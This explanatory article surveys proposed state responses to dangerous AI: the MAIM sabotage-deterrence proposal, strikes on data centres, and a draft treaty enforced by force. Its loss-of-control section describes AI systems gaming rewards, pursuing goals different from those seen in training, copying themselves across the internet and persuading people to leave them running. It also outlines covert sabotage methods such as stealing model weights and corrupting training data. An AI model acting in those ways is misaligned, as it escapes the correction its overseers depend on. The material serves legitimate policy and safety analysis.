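# Military and national-security responses to dangerous AI, and whether they make conflict worse

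## Why dangerous AI became a question for armies and security agencies

National-security responses to dangerous AI are ways states could use force, threats of force, espionage or direct state control to address the risks of advanced AI. They include sabotage of a rival's data centres, air strikes, treaties enforced by military force, government-run AI projects, and emergency action against an AI system that has escaped its operators. Some of these ideas already have official or semi-official backing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recount in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a race to human-level AI modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think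 tank CNAS, urges the US government to run a scenario exercise on when and how it would intervene against a Chinese project to build such AI. It also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China builds it first.

### AGI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of tasks. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about whether AGI is decades away, a few years away or already here. Superintelligence remains hypothetical, but American officials who use the word may mean ordinary present-day software. According to *AI sẽ chốt ai thắng ai trong cạnh tranh chiến lược*, an analysis by Vietnam's national broadcaster VOV, an executive order of September 2026 directs US federal agencies to write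 "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in communications that have no legal force.

People who expect superintelligence soon after AGI usually have in mind an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI and progress becomes rapid and self-reinforcing. An AI system writes code and runs experiments that yield a better successor, which does the same work faster, and so on. Rendall and colleagues extend the loop to hardware, since AI could also help design better chips and manufacture them at scale, and each advance would attract more investment. Because operators can copy a trained system, the number of AI systems doing research could grow as fast as the supply of compute (the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI). Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production before they change anything.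 The dispute matters for security because a slow transition would give other states time to adapt, while a fast one might not.

### Capability and the American lead in late 2026

The newest AI systems do expert work in several fields, according to their makers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) credits the company's models with solving two open problems in black hole physics and formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. It is the company's first public model rated "high" for the ability to speed up the development of new AI, and it is also rated "critical" for cyber risk, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). The research institute Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one capability index, finds that the best score has risen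 by 14 points a year since September 2024. Forecasts of superintelligence vary widely. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, thinks it possible within three to five years if current methods keep scaling, but stresses that they may not. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports experts who think it could come as soon as 2027. Governments have a more immediate reason for concern. In April 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was months away, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), and a hacking incident that summer involved OpenAI's own AI agents. By November the subject had reached heads of state. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use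 AI, according to the US Treasury secretary, although VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement.

The United States leads China in AI by somewhat more than half a year on most broad measures. Epoch AI puts the average gap since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14, and CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Reports that China has caught up tend to rest on narrower evidence. When Beijing-based Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Axios wrote that it had "all but erased" the American lead, citing tests of front-end coding. But in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model never gained the highest level of control in 41 hacking tasks, while the best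 American models did so in 20 on average. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives the gap as about 3 per cent, which is compatible with a lag of many months because scores bunch together on tests where every leading model gets close to full marks. In the CAISI results, DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by six points on a widely used science test but by 34 on an unpublished programming test. The real lead may exceed the published one. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months because American companies keep their best models in-house before release, and cites an estimate that the top American laboratories have some 16 times the compute of their Chinese counterparts. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that the gap could widen to nine months.

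### The dangers

Security agencies have reason to worry about a rival state gaining dominance, small groups misusing AI, and an AI that nobody controls. A measure that helps against one of these threats may do nothing about another or make it worse.

The main fear about rival states is that one will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. Nuclear weapons ordinarily rule out such a lead because a country under attack can still retaliate. Rendall and colleagues describe the worry that advanced AI could remove that ability by finding and destroying an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by running a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this. He argues that countermeasures could thwart such schemes and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. CNAS also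 cautions that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at a tolerable cost, and might fail.

Such doubts have not calmed the competition. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, who put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. If no lead is enough, measuring it more accurately will do little to reduce the fear of losing it.

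Criminals and terrorists pose a different problem. They could use AI to break into computer networks or develop biological weapons without building the AI themselves. Many developers, including most Chinese companies, publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and the developer cannot recall. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a well-run real one would be harder to break into. Military retaliation is a poor answer to such attacks because the attackers may have no territory and nobody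 may know who they are. Policing, safeguards on models and better computer security are better suited to the problem.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. Rendall and colleagues trace the danger to how AI is trained. Developers reward a system for behaviour that stands in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Good behaviour in training is also compatible with many different goals, so the system may behave differently once it is in use. A superintelligence with the wrong goal could consume resources that people need to live, even if it had no malice or consciousness. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more power and without interruption, which gives such a system a reason to copy itself across the internet or to persuade people to leave it running.

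How likely this is remains in dispute. In a 2023 review of the evidence, cited by Rendall and colleagues, Rose Hadshar found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large risk to human survival or that it poses none. Security agencies may struggle to deter an escaped AI, because threats work on leaders who have something to lose and the AI may have nothing comparable. The state where the AI originated would probably be among its victims too, and a military attack on that state could remove the engineers who would know most about how to stop it.

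### Terms from the study of war

Most proposals for a security response draw on older ideas about conflict between states. One of these ideas is deterrence, which means preventing an act by threatening a response that makes it not worth doing. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each kept enough nuclear weapons safe from surprise attack to devastate the other in return, so neither could expect to gain from striking first. Deterrence often relies on a red line, a stated threshold that is supposed to trigger a response if crossed.

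A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger, even though the rival is not about to attack. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 is a standard example, since Iraq had no nuclear weapon and was not about to acquire one. A pre-emptive attack is launched in the belief that the other side is about to strike, as when Israel destroyed much of Egypt's air force on the ground in June 1967. An attack on a rival's AI project would normally be preventive, because a data centre that trains a model poses no immediate threat. An intelligence explosion would blur the distinction. If a government believed that a rival would have a decisive strategic advantage within weeks, its leaders might feel as much pressure to act quickly as leaders who see an army massing on the border.

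A security dilemma arises when steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe and provoke a reaction. Before 1914, Germany built a battle fleet that many of its leaders regarded as protection. Britain, which depended on control of the sea, responded with more battleships, and both countries ended up with larger navies and deeper mistrust. Strategists also speak of an escalation ladder, a list of increasingly severe actions in a conflict, from spying to open war. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy chose a naval blockade and kept the higher rungs, air strikes and invasion, in reserve. The image can mislead because two governments may disagree about how severe an action is. For example, one may regard a cyberattack on a data centre as mild while the other may treat it as an act of war.

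### The responses, and the worries about them

The table below lists the main kinds of response. Armed forces already use AI, but strikes on data centres to halt a rival's progress and armed enforcement of an AI treaty are still proposals.

| Response | Who would act | Against whom | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, by cyberattack or covert damage; Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the proposal that rival states deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening it | Intelligence agencies and military cyber units | A rival state's AI project | A rival's decisive strategic advantage |
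| Strikes with missiles, aircraft or drones | Armed forces | Data centres, chip factories or power supplies in another state | The same, if sabotage fails or comes too late |
| Treaty enforcement, with force as the last resort | States that have joined a ban or limit on advanced AI | Any state or company that breaks it | The building of superintelligence by anyone |
| State-run development | A national government, with or through its AI companies | No direct target; the aim is to outpace rivals | A rival's arrival at AGI first, and theft of the technology |
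| Military use of AI, including autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action after activation | Armed forces | Enemy forces | Defeat by an opponent that acts faster |
| Emergency action against an escaped system | Governments, AI companies and operators of data centres and networks | The AI system and the computers on which it runs | Lasting loss of control |

Critics worry most that such measures could escalate into war. AI capability is harder to measure than a missile stockpile, and Rendall and colleagues warn that both sides could enter a confrontation believing they had a good chance of winning. The two leading AI powers have nuclear weapons, which should make their leaders wary of attacking but would also make any misjudgement far more dangerous. Automated forces could leave leaders less time to correct a misjudgement.

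Another worry is that AI could concentrate power, even without a war. If a government ran its country's most capable AI project in secret, courts, legislatures and voters could hardly inspect it. If the project also gave that government a decisive strategic advantage, no other country could effectively check its power. Leaving the technology with companies does not remove the problem, since Segal describes private laboratories that increasingly rival states in power and reach.

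The responses may also increase the original danger. A state has reason to hide its work and rush to finish it if it fears sabotage, and to cut back on safety tests if it fears falling behind. According to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI backed some form of slowdown after a series of incidents in which AI behaved unpredictably, but neither Washington nor Beijing seemed willing to follow. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in a passage that Qian quotes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian rivals. If he is right, they have only months to make AI safe without China's agreement.

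## Threatening sabotage to stop a rival's bid for AI dominance

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which governments should warn one another that they would disable any project likely to give a single state superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The three hope the threat would remove the reason to race and eventually lead rivals to accept inspections.

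The threat of sabotage is aimed at major powers, which have a lot to lose. For terrorists and small rogue states, *Superintelligence Strategy* relies instead on keeping advanced chips and dangerous models out of their hands. It also calls for Western countries to make more of their own chips and drones. The paper prefers these measures to a voluntary pause, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger a pause and no state could check that the others had stopped. It also rejects an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, arguing that satellites could easily spot the project and that China would not wait for it to succeed.

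### The argument for MAIM

The argument has four premises:

1. Superintelligence in the hands of one state, or in nobody's control, would threaten the survival of every other state.
2. The projects that could produce it are much easier to damage than to defend.
3. States that see such a project coming will therefore sabotage it before it succeeds.
4. Governments can turn this readiness to sabotage into stable deterrence by making their threats clear, limiting the damage and letting others check what they are building.

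A rival's AI project threatens other states' survival whether the rival loses control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keeps control, which would let it dominate everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two degrees of dominance. A state with the lesser degree could wreck an enemy's infrastructure with a cyberweapon but would still fear nuclear retaliation, while a "strategic monopoly" would overcome nuclear deterrence as well. They emphasize the speed of invention more than any particular weapon, because a country with sole access to superintelligence could develop every new weapon first.

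They expect the danger to come from an intelligence recursion, their term for fully automated research that could set off an intelligence explosion. In their example, an AI does world-class research at 100 times human speed and its developer makes 10,000 copies. Even if bottlenecks limited the overall speedup to tenfold, a decade of progress would take only a year. Critics including Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that one country could pull so far ahead when the United States and China are only months apart. But under these assumptions, a small lead could grow quickly. If the leader sped up tenfold and the follower did not, a seven-month lead would grow to about five years within six months.

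A rival would have reason to worry even if it trusted the leader's intentions, because the leader could lose control of its AI. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would accept a more than 10 per cent risk of losing control, because they would consider defeat just as bad.

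The claim that AI projects are easy to damage rests largely on the size of modern data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues say that those above ground cannot currently be defended against hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. The builders would have to cool the world's largest supercomputer underground and could hardly enlarge it later. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get at it, and rivals could sabotage it during the years of construction. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that powerful states could block supplies of the best AI hardware for months or years. A determined government could protect itself against some of this, but the effort would slow it down in the race. Even if a project is easy to damage, an attack may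 not set it back for long.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, as evidence that states would act. The United States never did so, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The episode is good evidence that fear of a rival's future power can make a president consider a preventive attack, but not that he will order one.

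### From espionage to strikes on data centres

MAIM's escalation ladder starts with espionage. Intelligence agencies would read the messages of an AI company's staff, hack their phones and watch its buildings. Hendrycks and colleagues think a single unknown flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program, would be enough to spy on most companies. Spying does no direct damage, but it helps a government judge how dangerous a project is and where it is vulnerable.

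The next rung is covert sabotage. Agents could steal the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, or bribe or blackmail insiders to tamper with them. Hackers could corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. Large training runs use thousands of chips and depend on software that copes with breakdowns, so an attack on that software can waste a lot of expensive computing. Developers might not notice, because training results are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such operations to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment equipment. Secrecy makes a diplomatic crisis less likely but weakens the warning, because a company that blames a disappointing model on bad luck will probably try again.

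The next step up is an open cyberattack, in which the attacker deletes code or disrupts a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant. The victim can now tell that it has been attacked, even if it cannot prove who did it. If cyberattacks fail, leaders may consider bombing or firing missiles at the data centre or its power supply. Hendrycks and colleagues think such strikes are probably unnecessary, but they expect some leaders to prefer them to letting a rival dominate or destroy the world.

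Iranian drones hit Amazon-owned data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* (Balents, 2026) calls this the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres in military history. Iran's Revolutionary Guard then published a target list with dozens of sites run by Microsoft, Google and other American firms. But Iran was retaliating for an American and Israeli military campaign, so the strikes are weak evidence of whether a state would start a fight to stop a rival from building superintelligence.

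At the top of the escalation ladder, a state attacks many data centres at once or threatens targets unrelated to AI. Such threats could frighten even a government willing to lose its AI project, but they would also turn a dispute about one technology into a general military confrontation.

### Making the threat stable

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect mutual vulnerability to keep the peace unaided. They propose several measures to stop sabotage from growing into war.

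The most basic precaution is to explain the escalation ladder in advance, so that both governments know which AI activities would provoke which response. The victim of a cyberattack on a training run can then recognise it as a warning about that project. Without that understanding, the victim might take the attack for the start of a war. Each side must also know that the other understands the ladder. The paper recommends tight controls on chip smuggling partly because the ladder is of little use against an extremist group that does not care about the consequences.

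They also advise states to develop better cyberattacks against AI projects, so that a worried leader has an option to try before missile strikes. During the Cold War, the superpowers put missile silos far from large cities. Striking a remote data centre would likewise kill fewer people and give the victim less reason to retaliate heavily. The benefit would be smaller if the attacker instead hit a power plant that also supplies a city.

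A less intuitive measure is to leave the projects open to attack. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that neither could hope to strike first and escape retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues want similar understandings against fortified data centres, because even a rumour of a bunker could persuade a rival that it was running out of time to act. For the same reason, they recommend computer security good enough to stop well-financed terrorists, but not the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

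Transparency is meant to spare harmless projects. Most data centres run ordinary services, and an attacker that cannot tell which ones are dangerous may hit too many. The threat of sabotage gives each government a reason to let inspectors in and prove that it is not building anything destabilising. The model is the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed flights over their territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments. Human inspectors might carry off trade secrets, so the authors suggest an idea they call speculative, in which an AI would examine the code on site and report only whether the facility was complying. They also mention joint off-switches, which would let states disable a dangerous project together instead of each preparing its own attack.

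The standoff would not last for decades. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that states grown rich on ordinary AI would eventually agree to develop superintelligence slowly, under international supervision and with a fair division of the benefits. The historical examples they draw on are only partly encouraging for such a long process. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020. Nuclear deterrence survived both withdrawals, but unlike the AI standoff, it did not require inspectors to distinguish ordinary data centres from dangerous ones.

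### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Hendrycks and Khoja call the comparison a teaching aid and accept that the two work differently.

| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | A nuclear attack | A bid for sole control of superintelligence |
| What the offender would lose | Its cities and much of its population | Its AI project, and possibly more at the top of the ladder |
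| When the other side acts | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| Kind of threat | Retaliation | Prevention |
| What the threat requires | Weapons that survive a first strike | Projects that rivals can find and damage |
| How long it must work | Indefinitely | For some years, until states can verify an agreement |

Hendrycks and Khoja liken MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They call such sabotage pre-emptive, although most of it would be preventive. Wildeford and Delaney object that sabotage lacks the reliable retaliation of nuclear deterrence and that victims may not know who attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that nobody has to retaliate if the aim is to stop the project, and that the risk of losing the project can deter a government even if it could not identify the saboteur.

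Unlike nuclear deterrence, in which a government responds to an attack that has already happened, MAIM has the disadvantage of requiring a government to attack first, based on an intelligence estimate of what a rival's computers will soon be able to do. MAIM also adds a new vulnerability to the nuclear standoff without replacing it, so anyone who bombs a data centre must still consider the possibility of nuclear retaliation.

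The penalty is also much smaller. Iskander Rehman of the research organisation RAND and his colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Suppose a government values success at 100 and an attempt costs 10. If sabotage destroys the project and does no other harm, trying is worthwhile unless the chance of sabotage exceeds 90 per cent. If a foiled attempt also brings losses worth 200, because rivals attack other targets as well, the threshold drops to 30 per cent. These invented figures help explain why the ladder extends beyond AI. A threat to attack only data centres deters a government only if the sabotage is almost certain to succeed. Threatening wider targets can deter at lower odds, but carrying out that threat would be far more dangerous.

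Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM would be useful even if a rival kept racing. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection, which would leave less for research. Threats tied to especially risky methods might push it towards safer ones. If it fortified its data centres and refused to negotiate after repeated warnings, other states would have a clearer idea of its intentions. However, they do not think any state would actually keep racing under MAIM.

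### What the defenders of MAIM concede and maintain

Hendrycks and Khoja, of the Center for AI Safety, agree with their critics that poor information and sudden breakthroughs could lead states to attack too early or by mistake. They also concede that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models. They write that rational states could not avoid escalation without cooperation.

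*Superintelligence Strategy*, however, blames these dangers on the race to superintelligence and says that MAIM only gives some order to what states would do anyway. Intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology, and military cyber units prepare attacks on it even in peacetime. Neither needs a treaty or a change of doctrine to do so. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* likewise reads the paper as a forecast that great powers will forcibly stop one another's bids for AI dominance.

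This defence is convincing for the bottom of the ladder, where spying and preparation are routine. It is weaker higher up, because a president might not approve a missile strike even if a plan for one exists. Hendrycks and colleagues also advise governments to build up their means of sabotage and leave their own projects exposed, which the defence does not cover. States might do neither without that advice, so critics can fairly ask whether the advice would make conflict more likely.

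Another dispute is about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state seeking total dominance is the one acting unilaterally, and that its rivals may defend themselves. They admit that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but expect that to change as governments grasp the stakes. They note that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. Until opinion changes, a state that sabotages a company's data centre is likely to look like the aggressor.

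Several critics argue that MAIM cannot work because it has no clear red line. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that "AGI" would be too vague a line and propose the start of an intelligence recursion instead. Another critic, David Abecassis, worries that a recursion could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months or years in most projections, and that governments could use inspections to enforce an earlier line if necessary.

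The proposed line leaves a lot of room for argument. A recursion means fully automated research, so a laboratory where AI did nearly all the work and a few people signed off on it might claim to be on the permitted side. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is rated "high" for speeding up AI development, but that rating alone would not put it over the line.

Hendrycks and Khoja think a threat can deter rivals even if it is vague about what would trigger it. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has brought down the US power grid. Courts enforce rules about "reasonable" conduct without defining the word precisely. Still, rivals may have spared the grid for reasons unrelated to the threat. Other governments may also struggle to see research being automated inside a company, whereas a blackout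 is obvious.

### The CNAS report and the reaction to it

In August 2026, *Superpowers and AGI*, the CNAS report on competition between the United States and China, brought the idea of stopping a rival's AI project by force to a much wider public. Its author, Jacob Stokes, is deputy director of the think tank's Indo-Pacific security programme and worked on national security in the Obama administration. He assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already exists, and considers the choices each government faces, from the race to build it until both have it. His recommendations are for Washington, whereas MAIM relies on both sides being vulnerable.

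He treats the danger as uncertain. He thinks China's AI community cares less about AGI than Silicon Valley does and may never make it the main goal. He also doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance, which weakens the case for an attack. And AGI might emerge so gradually that neither government could tell when the other had it.

The report discusses several options for intervention, but its only formal recommendation on the subject is the scenario exercise. Its nine recommendations also include better tracking of AI progress and diplomatic channels with China. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes a passage on sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack, in which Stokes suggests that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He describes missiles and bombs as the final option, which "would be the most dangerous and carry the most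 escalation risk".

Much of the coverage turned this into a call for air strikes. TechRadar's headline attributes the instruction to bomb to a former Obama official, and its article says he wants the United States to sabotage "the leading state's" AGI systems. The quoted words do not name China and could equally describe what any country might do if it fell behind. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, also calls the strikes a recommendation.

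According to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, Stokes told an online event that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should examine scenarios for disrupting Chinese efforts to develop AGI. He also wants officials to work out what intelligence would justify increasingly aggressive measures, though he has not urged an attack.

Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, wrote that the think tank's talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure was "indistinguishable from terrorism". It stressed the think tank's links to government and warned that such ideas could become official policy. It took Stokes's remark that the task was to "work backwards from the science to the policy implications" as an admission that he had wanted to influence policy from the start. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), a commentary published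 by 华侨网, gives a fuller account, in which Stokes compares the task to the way policymakers of an earlier era came to understand nuclear weapons. Its title calls the proposal for military strikes on Chinese data centers utterly reckless.

The commentary on 华侨网 acknowledges that a think-tank report is not American policy, but argues that openly discussing such strikes makes the atmosphere more hostile. It quotes the American arms analyst William Hartung, who warns that the strikes could lead to a shooting war between two nuclear powers. He considers it extremely reckless to attack data centres because of what somebody might do with them in future.

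Newspaper commentaries are poor evidence of how Beijing would react to an actual threat, but they suggest that an escalation ladder would be hard to communicate. MAIM needs both governments to accept that some data centres are legitimate targets under known conditions. Global Times rejects that idea and predicts that the global digital order would collapse if any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids could be labelled a strategic threat.

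## Force as the last resort behind an international ban on superintelligence

MAIM lets states keep competing as long as none gets too far ahead. Other people want to ban superintelligence entirely, and some of them would use force to uphold the ban. The best-known statement of this view is *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), published in TIME magazine in March 2023 after an open letter had asked AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, and has warned about AI for two decades, called the proposed pause far too little.

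He argued that learning to make superhuman AI safe could take 30 years or more, and that a failed first attempt would leave nobody alive to learn from it. It would therefore not matter which country built the AI. He called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces. If a country outside the agreement assembled a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

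Vice's headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, is fairly close to Yudkowsky's essay, which ranks preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. Some readers thought Yudkowsky wanted nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. He denied this and said he supports the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He meant a conventional strike on a data centre, even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated the case in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title sums up their prediction for superintelligence built with anything like current methods.

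### What the ban covers and how states would check it

In November 2025, four MIRI researchers turned the idea into a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Article I bars members from developing superintelligence or doing anything that materially advances towards it, because nobody knows how close they can safely get. Article II defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity.

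Nobody can test for that before a model exists, so Article IV limits the number of computing operations used in training. It bans runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and smaller ones need no permission. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the upper limit, and Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models above it by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not retrain them on a large scale.

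Article V gives each country 120 days to move its larger chip clusters into facilities that foreign inspectors can monitor. The rule applies to any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower training limit and two years to reach the upper one. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s, but may find it quite difficult to locate clusters of fewer than 100. New chips are easier to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones.

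Better algorithms have been cutting the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and those 16 chips could train it in a week. Anyone enforcing the ban would then have to look for small offices as well as giant data centres. Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts research on more efficient training methods and AI chips, but not on specialised fields such as medical AI. Officials would interview researchers and offer asylum to whistleblowers.

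When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, they did not think existing models could do much to advance AI research. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "high" for speeding up AI development, which makes that assumption less reliable. Inspectors might also have to check what finished models are doing, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than detecting a training run.

### Protective Actions under Article XII

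Article XII allows a member to take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the rules, or is about to. The target may be a member, a non-member or a private group. Under Article II, any unauthorised AI development above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so the accuser doesn't have to show that the developer intended to build it, only that the development breached the rules.

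A member should first try measures such as trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these fail, it may use force: it may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy the hardware in a military strike. It may skip the earlier steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". This exception could apply much of the time, because sanctions take months or years to work, while a country that already has the chips could move quickly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying all AI chips might extend the warning time to a decade or more, but they accept less warning so that people can keep using today's AI.

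Any member may act alone, without the approval of the Executive Council. The Council, which at first consists of only the United States and China, can recommend an action. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker may not use it to take territory or overthrow a government. The attacker must publish a statement that identifies the targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It must stop when the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has ended, the other side verifiably gives up or destroys its chips, or the attacker decides that the threat has passed. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action afterwards.

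A state that withdraws from the agreement must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment, and it remains subject to Article XII even after it leaves.

Arms-control treaties usually leave threats of force unstated. Scher and colleagues spell them out because they expect some governments to see superintelligence as a prize, and such a government may respond only to the prospect of losing its project. Yudkowsky similarly blames both world wars on governments that did not make clear what they would fight over. Scher and colleagues add that a treaty can limit force only if it mentions force. Those limits are useful, but written permission to attack could also give a pretext to a state that already wanted to attack.

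### How the ban differs from MAIM

The ban is meant to prevent an AI that nobody controls, whereas MAIM is meant mainly to prevent a rival's dominance, so the ban would apply equally to an ally's project or a joint one. It also demands more of the states that enforce it, since the United States and China would halt their own most advanced work and admit each other's inspectors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead. These demands make the agreement much harder to sign, but the enforcers could at least say that they obey the rule themselves.

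The permitted targets are narrower too. Article XII covers only AI hardware and anything that directly supports the forbidden work, and leaves out the wider threats at the top of MAIM's escalation ladder. Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, Scher and colleagues do not ask for data centres to be in remote places, because they think states could shut down most data centres without much harm to bystanders. That is plausible for a cyberattack but less so for a missile strike near a city.

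MAIM needs no treaty, whereas Article XII claims legal authority, both from the agreement itself and from the right of self-defence.

### The law on the use of force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against one another. A state may still use force with the Security Council's authorisation, or in self-defence under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs". The draft agreement relies on Article 51, on the grounds that the speed and scale of the danger may require "pre-emptive" action. Most of the action it describes would instead be preventive, meaning that it would address a threat that is not yet imminent.

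Lawyers have long disagreed about how early self-defence can begin. The strictest view is that a state may use force only after it has been attacked. Many lawyers also accept a strike against an imminent attack, citing the *Caroline* affair of 1837, in which British forces destroyed a ship that was supplying rebels in Canada. The American statesman Daniel Webster responded to the British that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". In 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's strike on the Osirak reactor. In 2002 the Bush administration claimed a wider right to act against threats that were not yet imminent by Webster's standard, but few governments accepted it.

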